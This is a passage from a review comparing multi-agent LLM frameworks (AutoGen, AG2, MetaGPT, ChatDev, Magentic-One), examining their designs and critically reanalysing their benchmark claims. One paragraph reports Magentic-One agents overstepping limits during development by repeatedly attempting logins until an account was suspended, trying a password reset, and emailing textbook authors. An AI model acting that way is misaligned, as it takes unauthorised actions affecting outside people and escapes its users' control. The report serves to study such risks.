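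For the spring program, a group might consist of a coder, a user proxy that runs the code, and a reviewer that compares each script with the student's request. The reviewer could catch the missing weights, but only if the manager selects it before the coder ends the chat. The developer can keep the coder from ending the chat first by restricting which agents may speak after which, for instance by allowing only the reviewer to speak after the user proxy. AG2 recommends such restrictions because a large group "can be hard to control". Each restriction makes the chat more predictable and a little more like ChatDev's fixed chain.

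Sharing everything also uses many tokens. As a rough estimate, let every message contain $m$ tokens and let the chat last $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the manager's model reads about $tm$ tokens to choose a speaker, and the speaker's model reads the same text to reply. The total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 2tm = mT(T+1)$$

If each message is 300 tokens long, the models process about 47,000 tokens over 12 rounds and 180,000 over 24. A fixed speaking order halves these totals because the manager no longer uses a model to choose the next speaker.

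### Adding a human

The simplest way to involve a person is to change one setting, `human_input_mode`. The AutoGen tutorial describes three options:

| Mode | When the agent asks a person | Limit on automatic replies |
|---|---|---|
| `NEVER` | Never | Applies as usual |
| `TERMINATE` | When a stopping condition is met | Starts again if the person replies |
| `ALWAYS` | At every turn | Does not apply |

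In `TERMINATE` mode, the student would see the slope of 3.5 when the assistant tried to finish, and could ask why the program had ignored the third column. In `ALWAYS` mode, the student could ask as soon as the first script appeared. The student could also press Enter to skip a turn, which triggers the automatic reply and runs the code, even if the student hasn't read it.

Wu and colleagues recommend starting a new application in `ALWAYS` mode, even if it will eventually run alone, because a person watching each step can find unusual cases and improve the prompts. The developer can switch to `NEVER` after some small-scale success. That switch calls for caution in scientific work, since a few successful trials may not include a table with very unequal uncertainties.

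### Magentic-One: a team with a planner

AutoGen's group chat manager chooses which agent speaks next but doesn't plan the work. In *Magentic-One*, Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) built a team on AutoGen with a more capable leader, the Orchestrator, which directs four agents. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads files, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which has no language model, runs them.

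The Orchestrator works in two loops. In the outer loop, it writes a task ledger that separates known facts from facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses. It then adds a step-by-step plan. In the inner loop, it fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

- Has the team completed the request?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
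- What instruction should that agent receive?

A counter goes up whenever the team repeats itself or stops making progress. When the counter exceeds its limit, which Fourney and colleagues set at two, the Orchestrator returns to the outer loop, where it reviews what went wrong, updates the facts and revises the plan. All the agents then clear their conversation histories and start again.

For the spring program, the Orchestrator could list the third column's meaning among the known facts, where it would survive a restart. If the Orchestrator left it out of both the ledger and its instructions, the Coder might start the second attempt without knowing that the readings had uncertainties.

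Fourney and colleagues divided the work by tool instead of by job title. They argue that a researcher and a data analyst might both need to browse the web and write code, whereas one WebSurfer can serve any task that needs a browser. The argument is plausible, but they left comparing the two kinds of team to future work. In their own team, agents that a task doesn't need can distract the Orchestrator. In 2024, a typical problem took dozens of model calls, and a single task could cost several dollars and last tens of minutes.

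Letting the agents work without supervision carried other risks. During development, a configuration error stopped them from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. In a few other cases they tried to recruit people, such as by emailing a textbook's authors. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because a human observer stopped them. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a later system in which the Orchestrator agrees on a plan with the user before starting and needs the user's approval for any new plan.

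### What a result "with AutoGen" measures

Magentic-One also shows why a score obtained with AutoGen is weak evidence about the framework itself. Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with AutoGen's ordinary group chat, which removed the ledgers, the planning and the explicit instructions. Performance fell by 31% on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks can require web browsing, files and code. Both teams ran on AutoGen and used GPT-4o, so the difference can't be due to the framework.

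The variety in Wu and colleagues' demonstrations supports the same point. Their chess game has two players and a board agent. In their system for supply-chain questions, a Commander passes work between a Writer and a Safeguard, which checks whether code is safe. Their main mathematics test uses only the assistant and the user proxy. Under Kim and colleagues' stricter definition, that pair is a single agent, so its score isn't evidence that teams help.

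To interpret a result, a reader needs to know the agents, their role prompts and tools, the base model, and the rules that decide which agent speaks next and when the conversation stops. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one workflow may not suit every application, and they leave open which tasks benefit from several agents.

### The split into AutoGen and AG2

Several programs are now called AutoGen, so readers need to know which one the researchers used. Wu and colleagues first developed AutoGen inside FLAML, a library for automating machine learning, and moved it to its own repository in October 2023.

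The project split about a year later. On 11 November 2024, AG2 announced, "We are evolving AutoGen into AG2!" Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, two of AutoGen's creators, administer this version under a new organisation. Microsoft regarded AG2 as a fork, a separate project that starts from a copy of existing code. Three days later, Microsoft's *Clearing Up AutoGen Fork Confusion* (2024) stated that the official project was still Microsoft's and that nobody at the company was involved in any fork. Microsoft had lost administrative access to `pyautogen`, one of the package names developers use to install the software.

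Microsoft was already rewriting its own version of AutoGen. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* dates the rewrite, AutoGen 0.4, to January 2025. Version 0.4 has an event-driven core, so agents respond to messages and other events as they arrive. A simpler layer called AgentChat provides ready-made agents and teams. Agents written in Python and .NET can work together. Magentic-One used an early form of version 0.4.

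The rewritten AutoGen was Microsoft's main framework only briefly. In October 2025, Microsoft previewed Agent Framework, the successor to both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another of its toolkits. Version 1.0 followed on 3 April 2026, according to the software company Atlan. Workflows in Agent Framework are graphs that connect agents and ordinary functions along routes the developer defines (Microsoft, 2026). Checkpoints save the state of a run. Microsoft's documentation says that group chat is still available, arranged as a star with an orchestrator in the middle. The preview also included a "Magentic" pattern, so Magentic-One's approach continues even though the framework it was built on is no longer actively developed.

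AG2 has also moved away from the original design. AG2 (2026) dates version 1.0 to 27 July 2026 and warns that it is "not a drop-in upgrade". The new package has no `ConversableAgent` or `GroupChat`. Its agents communicate through a central hub over channels with set rules, such as one question and one reply. According to AG2's *Release History*, the original classes continue in a separate package, AG2 Classic, which receives only critical and security fixes.

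### Which versions are still maintained?

In late 2026, developers are actively developing AG2 and Microsoft Agent Framework, but neither closely matches the 2023 version of AutoGen. Microsoft put its own AutoGen into maintenance mode on 2 October 2025, according to Atlan's *What is AutoGen*, and at first promised to keep providing bug fixes and security patches. The repository that Wu and colleagues started now carries a notice that AutoGen is "community managed going forward".

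The package names are confusing enough to affect research:

| Package | What it installs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| `pyautogen`, version 0.2 | The original design | Superseded |
| `pyautogen`, version 0.10 | Microsoft's rewritten AgentChat | Maintenance mode |
| `autogen-agentchat` | Microsoft's rewritten AgentChat | Maintenance mode |
| `autogen` | AG2 Classic | Critical and security fixes |
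| `ag2`, version 1.0 onwards | AG2's new design | Active |
| `agent-framework` | Microsoft Agent Framework | Active |

Someone who follows an old paper's instructions could therefore install the wrong program. The name `autogen` now leads to AG2's classic package, not Microsoft's. The name `pyautogen` first installed the original AutoGen, then in November 2024 a version that Microsoft said was not affiliated with its project. Microsoft later regained access, and the current release, which pepy.tech's *pyautogen* dates to 15 July 2025, points to the rewritten software. Microsoft's *pyautogen* tells users who want the older design to request version 0.2 with `pyautogen~=0.2.0`.

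Even that may not reproduce an early experiment exactly. The default role prompt that Wu and colleagues printed comes from version 0.1.1, and the wording may differ in later releases. The base model may be harder to recover than the software. In 2026, AG2 removed example notebooks that relied on unavailable or outdated models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the original model, researchers can rebuild an old team and run it on a newer model, but they can't tell from the new score alone whether the original result was sound.

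## What did the frameworks' own tests show?

Each of the three groups reported that its framework beat most of the alternatives it tried. The tests ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons are still useful because they show which parts of each system improved the results. Much of the improvement came from running the code and writing better instructions, and only a few tests can separate those effects from the effect of having more agents.

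### MetaGPT on short programming problems

Hong and colleagues ran MetaGPT on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of 427 short Python tasks. With GPT-4 as the base model, it reached a pass@1 of 85.9% on HumanEval and 87.7% on MBPP, both records at the time. Its HumanEval score was almost 19 points higher than the 67% OpenAI had published for GPT-4 alone, which they used as the baseline.

Most of that lead disappears in MetaGPT's own appendix, which reports tests of GPT-4 alone in three setups, run five times each. GPT-4 averaged 72.4% when given only the problem, 80.0% with an added instruction to reply only with Python code, and 81.2% when a text-matching rule extracted the code from its reply. The added instruction raised GPT-3.5 from 35.7% to 57.7%, a larger gain than MetaGPT's team of agents seemed to give GPT-4.

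MetaGPT's HumanEval score is 4.7 points (about eight problems) above the 81.2% for GPT-4 alone. Nearly all of that lead comes from the test-and-debug loop, in which the Engineer runs its code. Hong and colleagues found that the loop added 4.2 points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP. Without it, MetaGPT would score 81.7% on HumanEval, half a point (less than one problem) above GPT-4 alone. If both tests used the same version of GPT-4, the requirements document, system design and task list made almost no difference to MetaGPT's HumanEval score.

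That is not very surprising, because a HumanEval problem already names the function and describes what it should do, which leaves a Product Manager and an Architect little to decide. Writing whole programs is a fairer test of the company structure.

### MetaGPT on whole programs

Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT with other systems on seven of the 70 tasks in their own set, SoftwareDev. The seven tasks were five small games, a viewer for Excel files and a program for managing customer records. On their executability scale from 1 to 4, MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. MetaGPT's programs needed 0.83 manual corrections on average, compared with 2.5 for ChatDev's. Each correction usually changed up to three lines.

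These averages are less reliable than they appear. A second table in the appendix, also covering seven tasks, gives 3.9 and 2.1 instead. Seven whole-number grades, one per program, can't average 3.75, so the first table must use a different number of grades, but Hong and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also don't say who the graders were or whether the graders knew which system had written each program.

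The graders were also generous with the top grade. A 4 is supposed to mean flawless code, yet the appendix lists a Snake game and a brick breaker game that each earned a 4 and needed a correction for a type error (using the wrong kind of data). The graders may have scored some programs after repairing them. In the appendix, the basic version of MetaGPT, without the debugging loop, averages 3.36 over all 70 tasks. The same version averages 3.67 on the seven tasks in the main comparison, so those seven were probably a little easier than the rest.

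Three other systems scored 1, meaning complete failure, on all seven tasks: AutoGPT (an early single agent), LangChain (a toolkit) and AgentVerse (another multi-agent framework). They couldn't produce a working Snake game, so outperforming them shows little. The comparison also includes no successful single agent.

One of the remaining measures, productivity, is misleading. Hong and colleagues define it as tokens used per line of code, with fewer being better. MetaGPT used 31,255 tokens to write 251 lines, or 124 per line, while ChatDev used 19,292 tokens to write 78 lines, or 249 per line. MetaGPT scores better even though it used 62% more tokens for the same request, and a program padded with unnecessary lines would score better still.

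### ChatDev's test against MetaGPT and a single agent

Qian and colleagues built a much larger task set, the Software Requirement Description Dataset (SRDD). They started with descriptions of real software from platforms such as Google Play and the Microsoft Store, had a language model generate more, and refined the results with human guidance. The 1,200 requests cover 40 subcategories, with 30 in each. All three systems in their comparison ran on GPT-3.5 with the same settings.

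| System | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality | Tokens per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer (one agent) | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.142 | 7,183 |
| MetaGPT | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.152 | 29,279 |
| ChatDev | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.395 | 22,949 |

Qian and colleagues also asked people and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of programs. People chose ChatDev's program over MetaGPT's 88% of the time, but GPT-4 chose it only 57% of the time. Both preferred ChatDev's programs to GPT-Engineer's by wide margins. The paper doesn't explain why people and GPT-4 differed so much on MetaGPT. People may have noticed crashes that are hard to spot from the code alone.

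The paper argues that MetaGPT's and ChatDev's lead over GPT-Engineer shows the value of splitting a complex task into smaller ones. Almost all the support for this comes from ChatDev, because MetaGPT used four times as many tokens as GPT-Engineer, yet scored lower on completeness and consistency and only slightly higher on executability.

ChatDev, for its part, used 3.2 times as many tokens as GPT-Engineer and took over nine times as long. For the same tokens, GPT-Engineer could have made three attempts instead of its single pass and kept any program that ran. If the attempts were independent, at least one would run with probability

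$$1 - (1 - 0.3583)^3 \approx 0.74$$

The true figure would be lower, because a model that fails on a request once will often fail on it again. ChatDev's 0.88 would probably still be higher, but by much less than in the table.

### What the quality score leaves out

The quality score is the product of the other three:

$$0.5600 \times 0.8800 \times 0.8021 = 0.3953$$

ChatDev's quality score of about 0.40 is the product of its average completeness, executability and consistency, so it doesn't mean that 40% of its programs were good. Of 100 ChatDev programs, 56 would be complete and 88 would run. Between 44 and 56 would do both, depending on how these groups overlap, but multiplying the two averages gives 49 regardless, and the third factor, consistency, isn't a share of programs. The combined score also doesn't show why the systems differ. ChatDev's score is 2.6 times MetaGPT's, mostly because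 its executability is 2.1 times as high. Its completeness and consistency are only 16% and 6% higher.

None of the three factors measures whether a program gives the right answer. If the physics student's spring program uses the ordinary fit, it passes the executability test because it runs, even though it gives the wrong slope.

The program also passes the completeness test, even though it is wrong. Completeness is the share of programs with no placeholder code, and this one has none. An agent could improve its completeness score by deleting a half-written feature that the user had asked for. Qian and colleagues themselves describe information systems that return fixed, made-up values instead of looking them up in a database, and they consider the technology better suited to prototypes than to complex real applications.

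Consistency sounds as if it should catch the error, because it compares the program with the request. The comparison uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and texts on similar subjects usually get vectors that point in similar directions. If $u$ is the vector for the request and $v$ the vector for the code with its comments removed, the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

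$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A request about fitting a line to spring measurements will be close to any program full of words like `load`, `extension` and `fit`. The correct program differs from the wrong one by little more than the name `sigma` in a few places, so both should get almost the same score. The correct one might not even score higher, since the calculation doesn't run the code or work out a slope.

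Some direct evidence suggests that embeddings are poor at this job. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, analysed programs from ten models on two common benchmarks. Measures such as CodeBERTScore, which compares a program's embedding with that of a reference solution, had a correlation of only 0.16 with whether the program worked. These measures were much better at predicting how much editing a program needed. ChatDev's measure has a harder task, because it compares code with an English request instead of another program. The problem also persists in models newer than those of 2023. *ExecRetrieval* (2026), which is about the gap between code embeddings and functional correctness, describes earlier work that trained embedding models on pairs of programs that look alike but behave differently. This training made the models better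 at telling whether two programs do the same thing, which off-the-shelf embeddings can't do reliably.

ChatDev's consistency score rose only slightly, from 0.796 for the first draft of the code to 0.802 for the finished program. The rounds of completion, review and testing in between raised executability from 0.77 to 0.88.

### Why did each group's own system win?

The two rankings are opposites:

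| | Hong and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Seven from SoftwareDev | SRDD |
| Base model | GPT-4 for MetaGPT | GPT-3.5 for all systems |
| "Executability" | Human grade, 1 to 4 | Share of programs that compile and run |
| MetaGPT's score | 3.75 | 0.41 |
| ChatDev's score | 2.25 | 0.88 |

The tasks, the definitions and at least one base model differ, and each group ran its rival's software as well as its own. We can only guess which of these factors reversed the ranking, though the numbers narrow the possibilities.

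The two papers' results differ much less for ChatDev than for MetaGPT. In the appendix grades from Hong and colleagues, five of ChatDev's seven programs (71%) at least ran. With so few programs, that is compatible with the 88% reported by Qian and colleagues. But all seven MetaGPT programs got a 3 or a 4 from Hong and colleagues, whereas most MetaGPT programs didn't run in the test by Qian and colleagues.

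The base model is the most likely explanation. MetaGPT's agents have to write long documents in a fixed format and then follow them, which may be too difficult for GPT-3.5. When Hong and colleagues switched MetaGPT to GPT-3.5 on five SoftwareDev tasks, its average grade fell from 3.8 to 2.8. With the open-source DeepSeek Coder 33B, it fell to 1.4.

The weaker model can't explain the whole difference, however. Suppose that 41% of MetaGPT's programs run, as in the ChatDev paper, and that all of those score a perfect 4 while the rest score 1. The average would be 2.2, well below the 2.8 that MetaGPT scored with GPT-3.5 on its home tasks. So the tasks, the grading or the setup must also have contributed, unless the five tasks happened to give unusually good results. Grading programs after repairs would help explain the difference, since Qian and colleagues count a program with one missing import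 as a failure, but it might get a high grade once someone adds the line. Developers can also configure their own software more easily than someone else's, particularly when both projects are changing every week.

MetaGPT and ChatDev each beat the other in one particular test. Neither paper includes a comparison of both systems on the same model and tasks, run by someone with no stake in the result, which would settle which is better.

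### Which parts of the teams helped?

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much worse the system performs. Since the rest stays the same, an ablation avoids many of the problems of comparing two different frameworks.

Hong and colleagues removed roles from MetaGPT:

| Roles present | Executability (1–4) | Manual corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
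| Engineer, Product Manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Project Manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The trend is in the right direction, but it comes from two tasks, so changing one grade by one point would move an average by half a point. The bottom row also repeats the earlier oddity, as its supposedly flawless programs needed 2.5 corrections each.

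The lone Engineer is also a weak single-agent baseline. MetaGPT's Engineer relies on a file list and function definitions from other agents, so removing those agents takes away its instructions. A fairer comparison would use one agent prompted to write the requirements, then the design, then the code. The ablation suggests that planning documents help with whole programs, but it can't show that different agents need to write them.

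ChatDev's ablations are more informative. Qian and colleagues stopped the chain after a given step for the first four rows below, and ran the whole chain with one feature removed for the last two.

| Version of ChatDev | Completeness | Executability | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after first draft of code | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.251 |
| Stops after code completion | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.369 |
| Stops after code review | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.372 |
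| Full chain, including system test | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.395 |
| No communicative dehallucination | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.309 |
| No role descriptions | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.221 |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where 77% of ChatDev's drafts run before any reviewer or tester has looked at them, compared with 36% of GPT-Engineer's finished programs and 41% of MetaGPT's. Most of ChatDev's advantage therefore exists before the agents start checking each other's work. It could come from the design conversation, details of the prompts, or a preference for simpler programs, but the table doesn't show which.

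The later steps also help, though unevenly. Completion fills in many of the placeholders, but review and testing reintroduce a few. Testing raises executability by seven points, and the errors it deals with are mostly simple. Missing modules, undefined names and failed imports make up about 76% of those Qian and colleagues recorded, and a programmer would expect to find such errors by running the program once. As with MetaGPT, the improvement is partly due to the Python interpreter.

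Removing the role descriptions from ChatDev does the most damage, cutting executability from 0.88 to 0.58. Qian and colleagues see this as evidence of the "significant influence of multi-agent cooperation on software quality". They explain that without roles, the reviewer's comments became vague and the programmer made fewer changes. But this version of ChatDev still has all its agents and conversations, and it does worse than the first draft of the version with roles. The change removed a set of instructions, such as the one telling the reviewer to look carefully for bugs. A single agent could receive the same instructions one after another, but they didn't test that.

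### AutoGen's demonstrations

Wu and colleagues ran their largest test on the full MATH test set of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. An assistant and a user proxy running on GPT-4 solved 69.48%, compared with 55.18% for GPT-4 alone. The user proxy could run Python with a library for symbolic algebra, so the 14-point gain is mainly evidence that computational tools help a model solve these problems.

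Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they examined two problems closely, giving each system three tries at each. AutoGen succeeded in five of its six tries, and ChatGPT with its own Python tool in two. A debate between three agents, two arguing opposite sides and one moderating, failed all six. Its failures on the first problem came from calculation errors. Six tries are too few to rank the systems, but they show that three agents debating without a calculator can still get the arithmetic wrong.

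For question answering, one agent searched a collection of 5,332 documents and passed the closest passages to an assistant running on GPT-3.5. If the passages didn't contain the answer, the assistant could ask for more, which it did for about 19.4% of the questions. Wu and colleagues report that this second chance helped. Without it, on the first 500 questions, the system had a recall of 62.6% and an F1 score of 23.4%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

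$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Recall here is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply, and precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the correct answer. The two reported scores imply a precision of roughly 14%, so the replies often contained the right words along with many others. Only the assistant needed a language model, so the improvement comes from searching again, which one agent with a search tool could also do.

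ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, gives clearer evidence of the effect of adding an agent. A typical task is to find an apple, heat it and put it in the fridge. On 134 tasks, a two-agent system, in which one agent chose actions and the other carried them out, succeeded 54% of the time. ReAct, an established single-agent method, had the same success rate but ran on a different OpenAI model. When Wu and colleagues added a "grounding agent" to the two-agent system, success rose to 69%, above the 63% that the two-agent system achieved with the best of three attempts.

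The grounding agent supplied facts, such as the need to pick up an object before examining it, at the start and whenever the assistant had repeated an action three times. Wu and colleagues had chosen these facts by studying failed attempts and working out what the assistant didn't know, so the third agent was delivering the researchers' hints. They didn't report the natural control of putting the same hints in the assistant's prompt. In another demonstration, on 49 web-browsing tasks, a pair of AutoGen agents succeeded 52.8% of the time, 3.6 percentage points below a specialised method that has a model criticise its own output.

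Two of the tests compare a larger team with something close to a single agent. In the first, a four-member group chat with an engineer, a critic, a code executor and a user proxy attempted 12 handwritten tasks. With GPT-4 it completed 11, while an ordinary assistant and user proxy completed 9. It also needed fewer model calls, 4.5 per task instead of 6.8, partly because the pair sometimes failed to end its conversation. But when Wu and colleagues reworded the prompt that selects the next speaker, the same four agents completed only 8 tasks, a loss of three, which was larger than the group's two-task lead over the pair.

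AutoGen has the best-controlled test in the three papers. Wu and colleagues prepared 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, and compared their supply-chain system, which has a separate Writer and Safeguard, with one agent that both wrote and checked the code. Separating the jobs raised the F1 score for spotting unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5. An agent may be bad at checking code it has just written, and using a fresh context for that single job seems to help. The test covers only safety, so it doesn't show whether the Writer's answers became more accurate. In a separate trial with ten supply-chain questions, AutoGen's system and ChatGPT with its Python tool each answered eight correctly, but AutoGen's took the user a third of the time.

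The difference between 8% and 35% also suggests that better models need a separate checker less, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

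## What did outside tests of their software find?

Other researchers have run MetaGPT, ChatDev and AutoGen on tasks that none of the three groups designed. ChatDev usually did about as well as a single model or somewhat worse, and in the one test that reported the cost of both, it cost roughly ten times as much. MetaGPT usually did much worse. The main exception is a 2026 test using a newer model, in which MetaGPT did about as well as commercial coding agents on websites but failed badly on phone apps.

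Most of these testers were promoting a system of their own and comparing it with MetaGPT and ChatDev. They had little reason to put much effort into getting MetaGPT to work properly, so their own systems' scores deserve some caution. Their comparisons between an older agent team and a plain model are more trustworthy, because they wanted to beat both.

### Websites and games with a list of requirements

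The newer benchmarks give each system a detailed list of requirements and automatically check whether its software meets them. For the spring program, a test could supply the student's table and require the weighted slope, 2.02. A program that used the ordinary fit would fail.

Hu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Collaboration Networks for Software Development*, introduced rSDE-Bench, a set of 53 websites and games with 616 requirements. Each requirement has one test, and the score is the percentage of tests passed. Everything in this table ran on GPT-4o-mini:

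| System | Websites, basic | Websites, advanced | Games, basic | Games, advanced | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62.9 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 30.1 | 88.4 |
| ChatDev | 62.7 | 43.5 | 53.6 | 32.3 | 70.7 |
| AutoGen | 25.7 | 5.4 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| MetaGPT | 15.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 88.4 |
| EvoMAC (the testers' own) | 89.4 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 51.6 | 94.5 |

ChatDev ties with the model alone on websites. It leads by 11 points on basic games, but the single model's score has a spread of 15.5 points between runs, so the lead may be luck. MetaGPT and AutoGen score far below the same model working alone. Even MetaGPT's 15.4% may overstate its ability, because another framework, AgentVerse, got exactly that score on every run, and a nearly empty website might pass those tests.

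For the benchmark, two engineers also tried the generated programs by hand. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of tests passed, but only 0.30 with ChatDev's own quality score and 0.26 with its consistency score.

EvoMAC writes tests, runs the code and revises its team of agents after each failure. With just one coding agent and one testing agent, it passed 80.8% of the basic website tests, compared with 63.7% for a single agent without that feedback. Using a team for each job raised the score to 90.8%, a smaller gain than the one from the cycle of testing and repair.

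Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *E2EDev*, had no rival system in the contest. They took 46 popular web projects from GitHub and wrote 244 requirements for them, with 703 tests that click and type in a browser as a user would. A requirement counts only if all its tests pass. (*ProjectEval* (2025) also simulates a user, on websites and on programs that run in a terminal.) These are the percentages of requirements met, averaged over three runs:

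| Base model | Model alone | GPT-Engineer | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.7 | 53.8 | 44.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 50.8 | 42.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.8 | 42.1 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Max | 43.3 | 49.6 | 43.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-70B | 35.8 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 22.4 | 24.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| *Cost per project with GPT-4o* | *$0.016* | *$0.020* | *$0.195* | *$0.095* |

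GPT-Engineer, the single agent that ChatDev beat easily in 2023, beats ChatDev here with five of the six models, at about a tenth of the cost. Liu and colleagues found that ChatDev often left out required features, which they attribute to its chain of conversations. The coding agent gets general guidance from an executive agent but not the detailed requirements, much as the programmer in the spring example might never learn about the weighting.

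About 44% of MetaGPT's failures involved inconsistent code, such as missing files or syntax errors, and in many of these cases the programmer did not follow the Architect's file structure. Another 25% involved missing requirements, partly because the Product Manager rewrote or shortened the user's list instead of restating it as instructed. The remaining 31% involved incomplete or inconsistent implementations.

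Still, a score of zero probably makes MetaGPT look worse than it is. The tests find each part of a page by an identifier given in the request, such as `piano-key-a` for one key of a virtual piano. If the Product Manager leaves out these identifiers, a working piano can fail every test. Wrong names were also a problem on HumanEval, where Liu and colleagues got a pass rate of about 50% from MetaGPT with GPT-4o, and nearly 30% of the answers had the wrong function name. Hu and colleagues got 88.4% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the results must depend a lot on how the testers set MetaGPT up. The web-page tests can also be too lenient. In the published piano example, the step that should check for sound contains no check, so a silent piano would pass it.

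### Do newer base models help?

*TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used longer and more realistic requests. Its 125 use cases, which are step-by-step descriptions of how someone uses a system, come from a tourism system and an education system. A language model wrote 2,141 tests, and the researchers kept only those that the original programs passed. New code succeeded on a test only if an LLM judge first decided that it contained the feature and the code then passed when run.

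With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ChatDev succeeded on 23–25% of the tests and MetaGPT on 13–19%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, both scored between 16% and 20%. MetaGPT used two to four times as many tokens as ChatDev. On a smaller sample with GPT-5-mini, ChatDev dropped to 7% and MetaGPT rose to 26%, so which of the two does better depends on the model. The researchers' own team of five agents scored 45–57% with Gemini and DeepSeek. They didn't test an agent working alone, so it's hard to tell how much of the low scores is due to difficult tasks.

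They also had three developers grade 20 use cases on a scale like the one Hong and colleagues used, where 4 means perfect. ChatDev averaged 2.5 to 2.9 and MetaGPT 2.0 to 2.5, the reverse of the ranking in MetaGPT's own paper.

MetaGPT's best outside results come from *Compiling Large Multi-Modal Requirement Documents into Runnable Software Systems* (Kong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran everything on Gemini 3 Pro and asked for working copies of six large websites, including a wiki, a shop and a railway booking service. They also used 101 smaller Android apps. Alongside MetaGPT, they tested two commercial coding tools, Cursor and Copilot, as single agents, and their own system, ARC, which writes tests for each requirement before it writes the code.

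| Tests passed | MetaGPT | Cursor | Copilot | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki (32 requirements) | 76.7% | 54.4% | 52.2% | 91.1% |
| Travel site (152 requirements) | 18.8% | 36.3% | 23.8% | 75.4% |
| Average of six websites | 49% | 48% | 44% | 85% |
| Android apps | 3.2% | 25.1% | 30.8% | 68.3% |
| *Average tokens per website* | *0.8 million* | *3.9 million* | *3.6 million* | *21.1 million* |

On websites, MetaGPT matches Cursor with about a fifth of the tokens. This is far better than the earlier tests suggested, though MetaGPT's performance drops as the list of requirements grows. A stronger model probably explains part of the improvement, but it can't explain all of it, since MetaGPT met only 5.4% of the requirements in E2EDev with Claude Haiku 4.5, also a fairly recent model. MetaGPT did very poorly on Android because only 23% of its apps compiled, and an app that doesn't compile fails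 all its tests.

The newest base models in these tests, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, came out in late 2025. No one appears to have published a test of MetaGPT, ChatDev or AutoGen on a model released in 2026, so it is unclear how well the 2023 designs would work with today's best models.

### MASLab: many methods under the same conditions

Some of the disagreement between tests comes from differences in setup. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MASLab*, tried to remove those differences by rewriting more than 20 methods in one codebase. They checked each version's intermediate outputs against the original software, then gave all the methods the same inputs, token limits and scoring. The collection includes MetaGPT and ChatDev, but the main ranking covers general-purpose methods, on ten benchmarks of mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge and short coding problems. These are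 some of the average scores:

| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| MAS-GPT (designs a team for each question) | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| Debate between agents | 62.4 | 63.6 |
| Self-consistency (voting) | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| One model, told to reason step by step | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| AFlow | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| MacNet | 59.8 | 59.5 |
| One model | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| AutoGen | 53.8 | 57.6 |

With Llama, the best team is MAS-GPT, though it shares authors with MASLab. It scores less than five points above the plain model, and telling one model to reason step by step closes almost half that gap. With Qwen, the best method is voting, in which the agents don't communicate, and it scores less than two points above the plain model.

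AutoGen comes last in this table with both models. Its worst result is on HumanEval, where it solved 51% of the problems with Llama, compared with 85% for Llama alone. The test used only AutoGen's basic pair of a user agent and an assistant.

The choice of scoring rule affected results more than most differences between methods did. On a set of mathematics problems, AgentVerse scored 79.0% when a language model compared its answers with the correct ones, but 25.6% when a text-matching rule did. The language model agreed with human graders over 98% of the time, compared with 65% for the best text-matching rule.

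Some of AgentVerse's failures also came from its message formats. It starts by recruiting a team of agents, which the model must list in a fixed format. With the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, badly formatted output caused 57% of its failures on the mathematics problems and 53% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The figure was 22% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, although the published shares for that test add up to 102%. In the other failures, the team gave a wrong answer. This fits the earlier suggestion that GPT-3.5 couldn't handle MetaGPT's document formats.

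### Security and existing code

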